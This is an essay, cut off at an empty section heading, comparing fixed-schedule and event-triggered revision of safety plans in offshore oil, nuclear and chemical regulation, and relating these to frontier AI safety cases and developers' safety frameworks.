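# When to revise safety plans: fixed schedules and triggers in hazardous industries and frontier AI

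## What it means to revise a safety plan

In a safety plan, the operator of a hazardous activity explains how it will keep that activity acceptably safe. Oil companies write such plans for offshore platforms, and utilities write them for nuclear plants. Since late 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have published similar documents. Every plan describes conditions at the time of writing, and those conditions change. The operator may drill a new well, a contractor may go out of business, or an AI model may turn out to have an ability that nobody tested for. Someone then has to review the plan, but people disagree about whether a fixed schedule or a change in conditions should trigger the review.

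The US rule on offshore oil spills contains most of this question in about half a page. A company that handles, stores or transports oil seaward of the US coast line must submit an oil-spill response plan for approval to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), an agency of the Interior Department. Section 254.30 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs what happens to the plan after that. The text is in the eCFR's *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The operator must review its plan at least every two years and send BSEE any modifications, or else a written statement that there are none. Separately, it has 15 days to submit revisions for approval whenever one of these things happens:

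- its capacity to respond to a spill falls significantly;
- the worst-case discharge, or the type of oil at the facility, changes significantly;
- the spill contractors cited in the plan change their names or capabilities;
- the Area Contingency Plan, the public spill plan for the surrounding waters and coast, changes significantly.

A trigger is an event or measured change that obliges an operator to review or revise its safety plan before the next scheduled date. The two years are the maximum interval between reviews when no trigger has occurred.

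Every trigger in that list requires a significant change except the contractor trigger, which covers any change of name or capability. Presumably this is because a name is easy to check, and a plan that sends people to a defunct contractor is useless when a spill happens. The other triggers require judgement about what counts as significant. BSEE's *Oil Spill Response Plans*, an archived guidance page, lists an August 2013 notice devoted only to significant changes in the worst-case discharge.

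The eCFR's *Related Requirements for Outer Continental Shelf Facilities* defines the worst case for a drilling operation as the volume of oil that an uncontrolled blowout could release in a day, and the plan must show how the operator would cope with 30 days of it. The operator matches its recovery equipment to that volume, counting each device at 20 per cent of the manufacturer's rated daily throughput to allow for darkness, waves and thick oil. An operator that has planned for 10,000 barrels a day therefore needs equipment rated at 50,000 to recover the whole flow on paper. If new reservoir data raise the worst case to 15,000 barrels a day, the plan becomes wrong even though nobody has changed it, because the operator now needs equipment rated at 75,000.

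### Review, revision and re-approval

People often use "update" for three different acts. A review assesses whether the plan is still adequate and may leave the text unchanged. A revision changes the text. Re-approval is a new decision, by a regulator or other responsible body, that the plan may be relied on. Either a date or an event can trigger any of the three.

| | On a date | After an event |
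|---|---|---|
| Review | The operator checks the plan at least every two years | The operator or regulator checks the plan after a drill or a spill |
| Revision | The operator rewrites the plan every year, whatever has happened | The operator submits new text within 15 days of a trigger |
| Re-approval | Approval lapses unless the regulator renews it | The regulator decides on the text that a trigger has produced |

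An operator whose two-year review leads to no changes sends BSEE a letter, and section 254.30 does not require BSEE to make a decision in response. The review therefore does not renew the plan's approval. In principle, a plan could remain in force for decades under its first approval if no trigger occurred and BSEE did not intervene.

Under scheduled re-approval, by contrast, permission would end if no one acted to renew it. The Interior Department has proposed such an arrangement for some of its own regulations. According to BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), each would expire on a set date unless the Department extended it first, and future offshore rules would initially last five years. The existing regulations covered by the proposal do not include the spill-plan rule.

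The Minerals Management Service (1997), BSEE's predecessor, adopted the two-year interval after first proposing an annual update and a longer list of changes that needed notification and approval. Several commenters called the proposed revision requirements onerous and unrealistic. The final rule, *Response Plans for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line*, required a complete review every two years and also reduced the number of triggers, dropping several of the notifications and keeping those for substantive changes that affect the response to a worst-case spill. The agency cited the complaints as its reason for both changes and did not estimate how quickly a response plan becomes outdated.

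That settlement is still in place. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same two-year review interval and the same triggers as the 2025 text, though a different official receives the plans. In its 2025 agenda, BSEE said that it had last substantially updated the spill-plan requirements 28 years earlier, in 1997, and that it was preparing a new proposal.

### Who acts, and what happens in the meantime

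Under the offshore rule, the operator is mainly responsible for watching for the triggers. It also judges whether a change is significant and drafts the new text. In guidance for the Gulf of Mexico, the Minerals Management Service (2006) told operators to submit 15-day revisions "if and only if" one of the listed conditions applied. An operator that found a weakness outside the list could therefore leave it until the next two-year review.

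Under the eCFR text, an operator must revise its plan when its equipment, its oil, its contractors or the area plan changes. A spill or a drill that goes badly does not trigger this duty, but BSEE may require a revision if either reveals significant inadequacies. The plan may therefore not reflect the lessons of an accident until the next review, unless BSEE requires a revision or the operator makes one voluntarily.

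BSEE must also periodically review spill contractors' inventories against the combined needs of all the companies that rely on them, a check no single operator could make. Many companies cite the same contractors, so each plan can look sufficient even when the plans together rely on more equipment than exists. The agency may also order a company to resubmit a plan that is outdated, or one that "numerous revisions" have made difficult to use. Revising a plan at each trigger carries that second risk. BSEE has described many response plans as longer than 500 pages, and a document of that size, amended piece by piece, can be correct in each part but hard to follow in an emergency.

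The regulator's discretion mattered a good deal after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The two-year review and the 15-day triggers were both in force at the time. Petroleum News' *BSEE clarifies response plan requirements* quotes the bureau's director, James Watson, as conceding afterwards that existing plans "were not up to the task" of handling a massive offshore blowout. BSEE used its existing authority to demand stronger plans, and approved nearly 80 regional plans on that basis before it set out the approach in writing for the industry. Watson had an interest in presenting the new approach as an improvement, but agencies do not readily admit that plans they supervised were inadequate.

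Some industries add an outside reviewer who examines the operator's reasoning before anyone decides on it. Section 254.30 includes no such reviewer, and BSEE does both the reviewing and the deciding.

Under section 254.2 of the eCFR, a company may not use a facility without an approved plan, but it may operate for up to two years while BSEE considers its first plan. To do so, it must certify in writing that it can respond to a worst-case discharge "to the maximum extent practicable", and its contractors must confirm that their people and equipment are available.

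The rules are less clear for a revision. Section 254.30 sets a deadline for the operator to submit one but none for BSEE to decide on it, and it does not require the operator to stop or scale back in the meantime. Since section 254.2 makes compliance with the plan a condition of continued operation, the most likely reading is that work continues under the old plan. Anyone who proposes triggers for a fast-moving hazard needs to specify what happens between submission and decision, because even if the operator submits quickly, a slow decision leaves the activity running under a plan that the operator has reported as inaccurate.

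### Emergency plans, safety cases and frontier safety frameworks

The offshore document is an emergency plan, which sets out what people will do once an accident has begun. It names the person with authority to spend money and start the clean-up, lists a team available around the clock, and covers detecting the oil, predicting where it will drift and storing what the crews recover. Whether the plan is adequate depends mainly on the size of the accident and the response capacity, meaning the people, equipment and contracts available to carry it out. Both can change without anyone meaning to change the plan, so the triggers for revision mostly concern these two quantities. Operators must also test the plan by exercising all of it at least once every three years, so a scheduled review can take place before anyone has practised the whole plan.

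*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, by contrast, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. By default, the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Critics argue that a good case is very hard to write or review, so the exercise can create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

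Scope is the component that matters most for revision. In an illustrative safety case for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. They build in a margin for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that users wrap around the model, and for further training that uses more than 10 per cent of the computing power of the original run. Once the system has used up these margins, the developer must prepare a new case. A year's progress is partly a matter of the calendar and partly a measured change, so this example combines a fixed schedule with a trigger. It also closes part of the gap in the offshore rule, because an argument that holds only within stated limits does not support operating beyond them, although somebody must still have the power to make the developer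 stop.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It covers the whole organisation, whereas a safety case covers one system. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the first such policies appeared in late 2023, and more than a dozen leading companies have since published their own. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Meta, for instance, gave "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could matter if someone used a model to develop a biological weapon. If testers find that a model has such an ability, the developer must assess the risk more closely and may have to add protections before release.

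A capability threshold resembles an offshore trigger, but an offshore trigger leads the operator to change the plan, whereas a capability threshold leads the developer to apply the plan it already has, and the text may stay the same. A framework can therefore contain many if-then commitments about models without obliging anyone to ask whether the thresholds are still in the right place. It is also harder to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold than to measure a discharge rate. An engineer can calculate barrels per day by a stated method, but somebody has to choose which tests represent doctorate-level expertise in biology and what score counts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where analysts can often draw on historical rates of component failure.

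The documents also depend on one another. An offshore operator must revise its plan when the area plan changes significantly. Similarly, a developer whose safety case argues that its model falls below every threshold in the framework relies on those thresholds, and Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must justify them too. If the developer later changes a threshold, the argument may no longer support its conclusion.

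The most consequential difference between industrial safety plans and AI frameworks is who approves them. A regulator approves most industrial safety plans, while AI developers mostly adopt their frameworks themselves, though legislators have begun to attach duties to them. An oil company can argue with BSEE about whether a change is significant, but it cannot remove the trigger for revision. A developer that writes its own framework can usually change the threshold, the review date and the procedure for changing either, and then approve those changes itself. Its board may take the job seriously, but a revision schedule designed for a regulated industry assumes that someone outside the company will read the revised plan and can reject it.

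There are three positions on when to revise a safety plan. The first is that a responsible body should re-approve the plan at fixed intervals, so that it is reviewed even if nobody has noticed a problem. The second is that the operator should revise the plan when something it depends on has changed, because a hazard can arise before the next scheduled review. The third is that triggers should catch the changes people can describe in advance, and a maximum interval should catch the rest. Few people defend a schedule alone or triggers alone, and the offshore rule has combined them since 1997. The disagreement is mostly about which to rely on more, and so whether a short interval can make up for triggers that nobody acts on, or good triggers can justify a long interval.

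## The case for re-approval on a fixed schedule

People who favour a fixed schedule worry most about changes that nobody reports because each one is small. Suppose a chemical site stores 100 tonnes of a flammable liquid, and its operator must revise the safety plan whenever a modification raises that inventory by at least 10 per cent. Every six months the operator makes a modification that adds 7 per cent to the current inventory, so none of them triggers a revision. After five years and ten modifications, the site holds about 197 tonnes, but the fire crews still have a plan for 100. A five-year review would expose the mismatch as soon as someone compared the plan with the tanks.

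The trigger fails here because it measures each modification against the inventory just before it, so it misses the cumulative increase. A trigger measured from the last approved plan would require a revision after one year, when the second modification took the total increase to 14.5 per cent. Even a two-year review would come later, when the inventory was 31 per cent above the plan. The example is therefore evidence against badly designed triggers more than against triggers in general.

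Triggers are harder to defend when several things change at once. Suppose the expected yearly harm from leaks is the product of four quantities: how often leaks occur, how much the site stores, how long crews take to arrive and how many people live nearby. If each has risen by 9 per cent since the last approved plan, the expected harm has risen by about 41 per cent, although no single quantity has reached a 10 per cent trigger. A trigger on the total would catch this, but only if the operator recalculated the total. That recalculation is much of the work of a full review, and a fixed date is a simple way to make sure somebody does it.

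Ageing equipment and staff turnover are also hard to capture in a list of triggers. A pipe corrodes a little each year and experienced operators retire one at a time, so there may be no single day when anyone would say the plan had become wrong.

### The nuclear Periodic Safety Review

Nuclear regulators have worked this idea out in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, set out the procedure in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). A plant's operator carries out the first review about ten years after startup, then another every ten years until the plant closes.

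The IAEA chose ten years between reviews because of the changes likely in that time. Scientists and standards bodies revise their views, modifications accumulate, equipment ages, staff and managers change, and people may build houses or factories near the plant. With a longer gap, the operator might also lose the people who remember the last review. These reasons are sensible, but the IAEA bases them on "international experience" and doesn't estimate how quickly problems build up or how many a shorter interval would catch.

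A draft revision that the IAEA circulated in July 2025, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps the ten-year interval. Its list of reasons now includes lessons from major accidents elsewhere and new information about hazards that change over time. The draft was still at the member-state comment stage in late 2025, according to *DS535*, a status page kept by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS.

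The operator and the regulator first agree on the review's scope, its timetable and the standards that the reviewers will apply. The operator records the agreement in a "basis document", which the regulator approves or confirms. The document also sets cut-off dates, after which the reviewers disregard new standards and information. Without these dates, teams working in parallel could judge the plant against different standards.

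The teams then examine 14 "safety factors". In the wording of the 2025 draft, they are:

- for the plant itself, its design, the actual condition of its equipment, whether that equipment is qualified for its job, and ageing;
- for the safety analysis, deterministic analysis (working through specified accidents), probabilistic assessment (estimating how likely they are), and the analysis of hazards such as fires and floods;
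- for experience, the plant's own safety performance and lessons from operations there and elsewhere;
- for management, the organisation and its safety culture, operating limits and procedures, human factors, and emergency planning;
- for the environment, the plant's radiological impact.

For each factor, the team compares the plant with current standards and practices and with the terms of its licence. This comparison is the procedure's main way of accounting for knowledge that changes outside the plant. An operator can comply with every condition of a licence from the 1980s and still have a long list of deviations, because engineers now expect more. The team records both strengths and deviations, and proposes improvements.

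In the next step, which the IAEA calls the global assessment, a group from several disciplines, including people who took no part in the earlier reviews, looks at all the findings together and judges whether the plant is fit to go on operating. The group has to consider whether deviations that are acceptable singly are still acceptable in combination, which is the problem of the four 9 per cent increases. It may also let a strength offset a weakness. For example, well-trained operators with good procedures might make up for the lack of automatic protection against a fault that is very rare and develops slowly. The group may use probability estimates, but the IAEA advises against deciding on numbers alone.

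The operator puts the improvements it considers reasonable and practicable into a single plan with dates. The regulator reviews the report, may ask for more, and agrees the timetable. The IAEA expects the whole process to take no more than three years, and usually less after the first review. The 2025 draft adds that the operator should finish most of the improvements well before the next review.

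The IAEA guide is stricter than the offshore spill rule about the period before improvements are in place. The operator has to justify continuing to operate during that period, and if the risk is unacceptable, it should halt the relevant operations until it has made the modification or taken adequate interim measures.

### Review without re-approval

Whether a periodic safety review amounts to re-approval depends on the country. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), in *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), calls the review a self-assessment that the licensee performs and reports to the regulator. In some countries the regulator's examination of it leads to a formal decision, such as new licence conditions, while in others the examination is part of ordinary oversight and leads to no separate decision. WENRA was explaining why the public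 does not automatically have a say in these reviews, so it had some reason to stress that they are technical exercises. But GRS likewise reports that some jurisdictions consistently use the review to decide whether a plant may continue operating and others do not.

The difference between scheduled review and scheduled expiry matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A plant can keep running while a review is late, but if its permission is about to expire, delay could force it to stop, so the operator has a strong reason to produce a convincing case on time. However, an overstretched regulator may renew everything, because closing a power station over a late review would be hard to defend. The IAEA and WENRA documents support scheduled review much more directly than scheduled expiry.

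The IAEA calls routine reviews, and special reviews after important events, the "primary means of ensuring safety", and does not present the ten-year review as a replacement for them. It says they are usually too narrow, since they do not always take full account of accumulated modifications, ageing or advances in science. It also accepts that some states do without the ten-year review and deal with safety issues, significant events and new standards as they arise. It considers that such a programme can achieve the same results if it has enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour. The argument from accumulation therefore favours a comprehensive review, and a fixed date is a reliable way to get one, though apparently not the only way.

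### When the plant stays the same and the hazard estimate changes

Some evidence suggests that scheduled reviews pick up new outside knowledge. The US Department of Energy runs laboratories and nuclear facilities whose safety depends partly on estimates of earthquakes, floods and high winds. In *Report on the Implementation of Periodic Natural Phenomena Hazard Assessment Reviews* (2015), the department found that most sites had updated their seismic hazard analysis as part of their ten-year review. Where the review showed a greater hazard, sites evaluated the change, altered buildings and equipment or added controls, and revised their safety documents.

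Even if nothing changes at a site, geologists may revise their estimate of how hard the ground might shake, and a building that was strong enough under the old estimate may not be under the new one. A trigger could cover this case in principle, but somebody would have to follow the research and decide which publication counted. The DOE findings do not show how many of these updates would have happened without a fixed schedule, since seismologists at a well-run site might have raised the alarm before the tenth year. Site offices also complained that it was unclear which sites, facilities and hazards the requirement covered, so people could still disagree about when the duty applied despite the fixed date.

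### Five-year schedules for chemical plants

Chemical regulators use shorter intervals. The EU's Seveso III Directive, adopted in 2012, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold the most, must write a safety report showing that they have identified the major accidents that could happen and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. As adopted, the directive requires them to review the report at least every five years and update it where necessary.

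The same clause requires an earlier review after a major accident at the site. It also provides for a review at any other time when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, either on the operator's initiative or at the authority's request. That knowledge can come from accidents and near misses elsewhere. The EU therefore uses both a fixed schedule and triggers to bring in outside knowledge, but the second trigger works only if someone decides that a new fact is important enough to act on.

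In practice, the fixed date seems to prompt most reviews. The UK has similar rules, known as COMAH. SLR, a consultancy, reports that most companies wait until the five-year deadline approaches before they start a review, although the regulations also require one on other grounds. It adds that each change at a site may seem routine on its own. SLR gives no figures and has a commercial interest in telling companies that they review too little, but its account is plausible because the deadline is the only ground for review that needs no judgement from the operator.

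The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, in 1992. Under the rule, an employer that handles threshold quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must first carry out a process hazard analysis, which is a structured study of what could go wrong in a process, what the consequences would be and which safeguards would prevent or limit them. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the analysis so that it matches the process as it currently runs.

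The 1992 rule also requires the team doing this work to have expertise in engineering and in operating the process. The team must include an employee with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The employer must keep the results for as long as the process exists. OSHA does not approve each revalidation, so the rule requires scheduled review and revision but not re-approval. The review's value depends on the team being willing to reopen conclusions that its members or their colleagues reached five years earlier.

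### Who has to decide that a review is due

When operators watch for their own triggers, as under the offshore spill rule, they also pay for the revisions that follow. This arrangement can fail even if everyone is honest. A manager who thinks a change is probably minor has an incentive not to look into it further, and the regulator may never learn that anyone considered whether the plan needed revising.

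With a fixed date, an inspector who knows nothing about the plant can tell whether the review is late. This is perhaps the best argument for a schedule, because even a well-designed trigger, measured from the right baseline, depends on someone making the measurement and reporting it. A fixed date does much less to guarantee the quality of the review. An operator can meet the deadline by resubmitting the old plan with a new date, which is why the IAEA specifies what the review must contain and has the regulator examine the result.

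A schedule also helps regulators plan. The IAEA's 2025 draft asks the regulator to appoint a project manager, set review criteria and identify which experts will be available, and these tasks are easier with notice. A regulator with 40 plants on a ten-year cycle can stagger the reviews and expect four a year. If it relied on triggers, an accident that exposed a flaw common to all the plants could bring in 40 revisions within weeks, while its staff were busy with the accident. Such an accident would lead to special reviews under a schedule too, but the rest of the work would remain predictable.

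Reviewing every ten years burdens the operator, because a decade of problems produces a large programme of repairs all at once. The IAEA concedes that states which handle safety issues as they arise avoid this. In *Periodic review*, Risktec, another consultancy, acknowledges that a wide-ranging review can strain resources heavily. It argues that a well-managed review reconnects the safety case with the real plant and the people who run it, provided the reviewers do more than read the documents.

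### Behaving well for the review, and waiting for it

For frontier AI, the most direct comparison of review timing addresses a related question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three options for when an outside reviewer should check whether an AI developer is following its own framework. It does not address whether the framework is adequate or when the developer should revise it, and a developer could pass every such check while following a framework that was years out of date. The comparison is based on reasoning from auditing practice in other industries, and the paper did not test the three options against each other.

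| Timing | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The company can fit the review around its other work | Gaps may be long, and the company may choose a moment when it expects a good result |
| Time-based | Attention is regular, and outsiders know when to expect a review | The date may come too late for a fast-moving technology, or so often that staff tire of it |
| Event-based | The review comes at a risky moment, such as a model release or after a major incident | It may delay a release, which companies will resist, and problems can grow between events |

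Homewood and colleagues suggest ad hoc reviews only for a company that wants to do the minimum. For their two more demanding options, they suggest a review every 12 months, partly because event-based reviews could become burdensome for a company with many models.

The paper also identifies a weakness of fixed dates that applies well beyond AI. Staff who know when the reviewers are coming may temporarily change how they work, which the paper calls "review-time behavior". This matters less when an event such as a model release triggers the review, because extra care just before a release comes at the right time. An industrial operator could similarly fill vacancies and clear a maintenance backlog shortly before a scheduled review, so that the plan describes the site at its best.

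The nuclear procedure partly addresses this problem. Reviewers look at years of operating experience, compare radiation measurements with those in the last review, read the records of emergency exercises and walk around the plant. A few good weeks make little difference to a decade of records. The IAEA also recognises that organisations struggle to judge their own staff objectively, and suggests outside specialists for subjects such as human factors and safety culture. A five-year review that consists mainly of rereading a report has far fewer of these safeguards.

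There is a further reason to hold some framework reviews away from release dates. A developer that fails a compliance check has to change what it does, but one that is deciding whether to revise its framework can also loosen the requirement. The temptation to do so is likely to be greatest when the requirement is blocking a launch. A review on a date unconnected with any launch removes some of that pressure, although a developer that releases models every few weeks may not have such a date.

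Serious changes may also have to wait years for a scheduled review. Suppose the cut-off date for a nuclear review falls in January, and in February seismologists publish a much higher estimate of the local earthquake hazard. The next cut-off is nearly ten years away, and the review after it could take up to three more years. A shorter interval would reduce the wait but make each review more routine, and no practical interval is short enough for a hazard that can change within days. Major accidents have also happened after scheduled reviews that failed to prevent them.

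Defenders of the schedule reply that nobody should wait for it. Under the 2025 draft, an operator that finds an immediate and significant risk must act promptly and tell the regulator, even if the review is unfinished, and the IAEA expects routine and special reviews to continue between the ten-year ones. This is a good reply, but it relies on triggers for the most urgent cases and assumes that the date does not lead people to postpone reviews. If SLR is right that most companies wait for the five-year deadline, the deadline may be producing reviews that would never have happened, or delaying some that would have happened sooner. SLR does not compare these companies with similar ones that have no deadline, so it cannot show which of these is happening.

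## The case for revision when something changes

Supporters of event-driven revision point out that risk does not change on a fixed schedule. Suppose an operator connects a new high-pressure well to a platform four months after a three-yearly review. If the safety plan changes only at reviews, the crew works for the next 32 months from a plan that doesn't account for the new well. On a neighbouring platform, nothing important changes in those three years, but its engineers still have to rewrite a plan that was already right, and the regulator's specialists still have to read it. No single interval would suit both platforms, because the first needs a revision after four months and the second needs none in three years.

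The wasted effort matters because a regulator has a limited number of fire and well engineers, and while they are reading a resubmitted document they can't be offshore checking whether the crew follows it. Another argument is that if specialists rebuild a plan every few years to satisfy a regulator, the people who run the plant may stop thinking of it as theirs, whereas a plan that engineers amend whenever they alter the equipment is more likely to match the equipment. This is plausible but hard to test. The closest thing to a test is probably Britain's decision to stop requiring offshore operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years.

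### Britain's offshore reform

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, and regulations made in 1992 put this into law. The operator had to submit the case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and then submit a new one every three years. An installation could not operate without a case that HSE had accepted, so the three-year rule was close to scheduled expiry.

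Complaints about paperwork began before any three-yearly resubmission fell due. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) and found a widespread feeling that preparing and submitting a case was unduly bureaucratic. The managers generally supported safety cases, though, and thought the regulations had made decisions about risk more systematic. HSE put the industry's compliance costs at £1.2–1.4 billion to the end of 1995. That figure covers the introduction of the whole regime, including repairs to installations, so it cannot be used to work out what a three-year cycle cost.

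In 2004, HSE consulted on replacing the regulations. It wanted to reduce the burden on operators and itself, make the safety case more useful to the operator, and move staff from assessing documents to inspecting installations. The new regulations took effect in April 2006 and gave each installation one safety case for its whole life. The operator had to get HSE's acceptance before making a "material change" and had to carry out a thorough review at least every five years. HSE could also order a review at any time.

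HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) illustrates the saving with a production platform that operates for 25 years:

| Safety case submitted for assessment | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operations with another installation | 3 | 0 |
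| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

Only six of the ten submissions saved come from ending the three-yearly update. The other four come from HSE replacing the design and combined-operations cases with simpler notifications. HSE also assumed that two of the material changes would coincide with three-yearly updates, so the total of 16 may count two submissions twice. The table leaves out the thorough reviews, though the operator would still carry out at least four. The figures also rest on the assumption that there would be four material changes under both sets of rules, but an operator might be less careful about declaring changes when it no longer has to resubmit the whole case.

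HSE counted submissions but did not convert the saving into money. *The Offshore Safety Regime* (Gibson, 2003), a trade writer's account of an industry conference on the proposals, reports that HSE charged about £160 an hour for its assessors, and that even a case that raised no queries cost several thousand pounds to assess. The operator would also have had to pay its own engineers and consultants. These are small sums for an oil platform, which suggests that saving specialists' time was a better reason for the reform than saving fees.

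### The objections, and what HSE learned later

Gibson doubted the wisdom of reducing scrutiny by HSE's assessors, who were best able to check the risk calculations, while asking more of a workforce that mostly could not check them. In *Proposed replacement of Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, lawyers at CMS expected some in the industry to regret losing the separate safety case for combined operations, which made two crews unfamiliar with each other plan together. That safety case was tied to an event, so someone who favours triggers could accept the objection without wanting the three-year cycle back.

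Gibson also said the deadline gave the regulator more power over operators. With about five weeks left before an installation would have to stop, an assessor could insist on extra work and the operator had little choice but to do it. He presented this as an abuse, because assessors had pet concerns and operators could not appeal. Supporters of scheduled re-approval could answer that a deadline is meant to give the regulator this power. The reform reduced that power. Under the proposals that CMS summarised, an operator could appeal to a minister, and the existing case stayed in force if HSE rejected a revision.

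Keeping the old case in force makes sense when the operator wants to install new equipment, because without permission the operator carries on as before. It makes less sense when the revision responds to something the operator has learned about the existing plant. In that situation, continuing to operate as before is the problem, and HSE has to use its other enforcement powers to deal with it.

Regulations made in 2015 kept this structure and now cover all offshore oil and gas operations in British waters. The operator must submit any revision that makes a material change, normally at least three months ahead, and the revision takes effect only once the regulator has accepted it. At least for planned changes, this means the operator cannot make the change while it waits for an answer, a point the American spill-plan rule leaves open.

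A material change does not restart the five-year review cycle. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the regulator assesses only the parts of the case that the change affects, so nobody has looked again at the rest. Under the 1992 rules, HSE assumed that a material-change submission would reset the three-year cycle. The current rule protects better against a slow build-up of small changes, because an operator cannot keep postponing the full review by revising one chapter at a time. The full review team should include people who neither run the installation nor maintain the case. The operator sends HSE a summary within 28 days, but HSE does not have to accept the case again.

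HSE concluded in 2020 that the reform had met its aims. The evidence is thin, partly because no operator was working under the 2005 regulations by then and HSE had agreed that a "light touch" review was enough. An operational expert carried out a desk study of the original aims, and HSE surveyed operators, safety representatives and its own inspectors. Of those who answered, 20 of 21 people in the operators' survey, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that the safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. None of the surveys included a question about the interval. HSE said it had moved significant resources into inspection, but it published no inspection hours and did not compare accident or leak rates before and after the change. It said only that one could argue that more inspection helps improve safety.

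Britain's regulator dropped three-yearly resubmission, kept a five-year review and remained satisfied with the result. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, an independent British panel found the regime robust on the whole, and the European Union based much of its 2013 offshore safety directive on it. Neither judgement isolates the effect of the longer interval.

The reform reduced how often safety cases had to be submitted, but this did not make them shorter. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) complain of documents 800 to 1,000 pages long that crews cannot use, and of a drift towards box-ticking. Their complaint is more credible because they are offshore industry consultants who openly ask whether safety cases mainly keep people like them in well-paid work. They argue that much of the length comes from the requirement that each case be self-contained,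 with enough detail for every specialist at the regulator.

Thompson and Taylor add that once the regulator has accepted a case, it can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the case. This overstates the restriction, because HSE can also direct a thorough review, most likely when it suspects that the case no longer reflects the installation. But grounds for that suspicion have to come from inspectors' visits, workers' complaints or incidents, so the reform depended on HSE spending the saved time offshore.

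### Management of change

A material-change rule works only if the operator notices a change before making it. Hazardous industries use a procedure called management of change for this. The 1992 US chemical safety rule that contains the five-yearly hazard analysis also requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a hazardous process. The one exception is a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original specification. An identical valve needs no assessment, but one with a different seal does, because the process fluid might dissolve the new material.

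Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes needed to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Duration is included because a temporary fix can easily become permanent. The employer must inform and train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts, and must update its safety information and procedures to match.

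The best practical argument for triggers is that they prompt a review while the reasons for a change are still easy to find. An engineer who has just proposed a new valve remembers why and has the drawings at hand. A reviewer who finds the valve four years later may have to reconstruct the decision from a purchase order. Reviewing the change when it is proposed also means it can be rejected at little cost, before anyone has bought or installed anything.

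Management of change deals only with changes that someone proposes, though, so it misses changes such as corrosion or new housing nearby. A deliberate change also bypasses the procedure if the person making it considers it a replacement in kind. Operators have sometimes left important changes undeclared, and honest mistakes about what counts as a change have the same effect.

### Which changes need permission

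Once an operator has identified a change, someone must decide whether it needs the regulator's approval. Leaving every decision to the operator would remove the outside check, but the paperwork would return if every change went to the regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets detailed rules for this decision in section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59).

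The rule takes as its baseline the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and works through the accidents that it must withstand. In the version that the NRC adopted in 1999, the operator may alter the plant or its procedures without prior approval unless the alteration requires a change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence, or meets any of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if the alteration would:

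- increase the frequency of an accident already analysed, or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, by more than a minimal amount;
- increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
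- depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The last criterion stops an operator from making a change look harmless by adopting a more lenient calculation. For changes it makes on its own, the operator keeps a written evaluation that inspectors can examine and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must also update the safety analysis report at least that often, so even this rule relies on a fixed schedule to keep the baseline current.

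Engineers need a number to apply "minimal" consistently. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than 10 per cent of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5. The margin is 20, so the first change may add up to 2 units, and the second may then add up to 1.8. After ten increases of the maximum size, the dose is about 18 and the operator has used 65 per cent of the original margin. None of these changes needs approval on this ground unless the dose reaches a lower guideline value for that type of accident.

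The creeping chemical inventory in the earlier example had the same moving baseline. Here, however, the permitted increases shrink as the dose approaches the limit, so the dose can never exceed it. A trigger with a moving baseline is much less dangerous when there is also a fixed ceiling.

### Continuous oversight instead of a ten-year review

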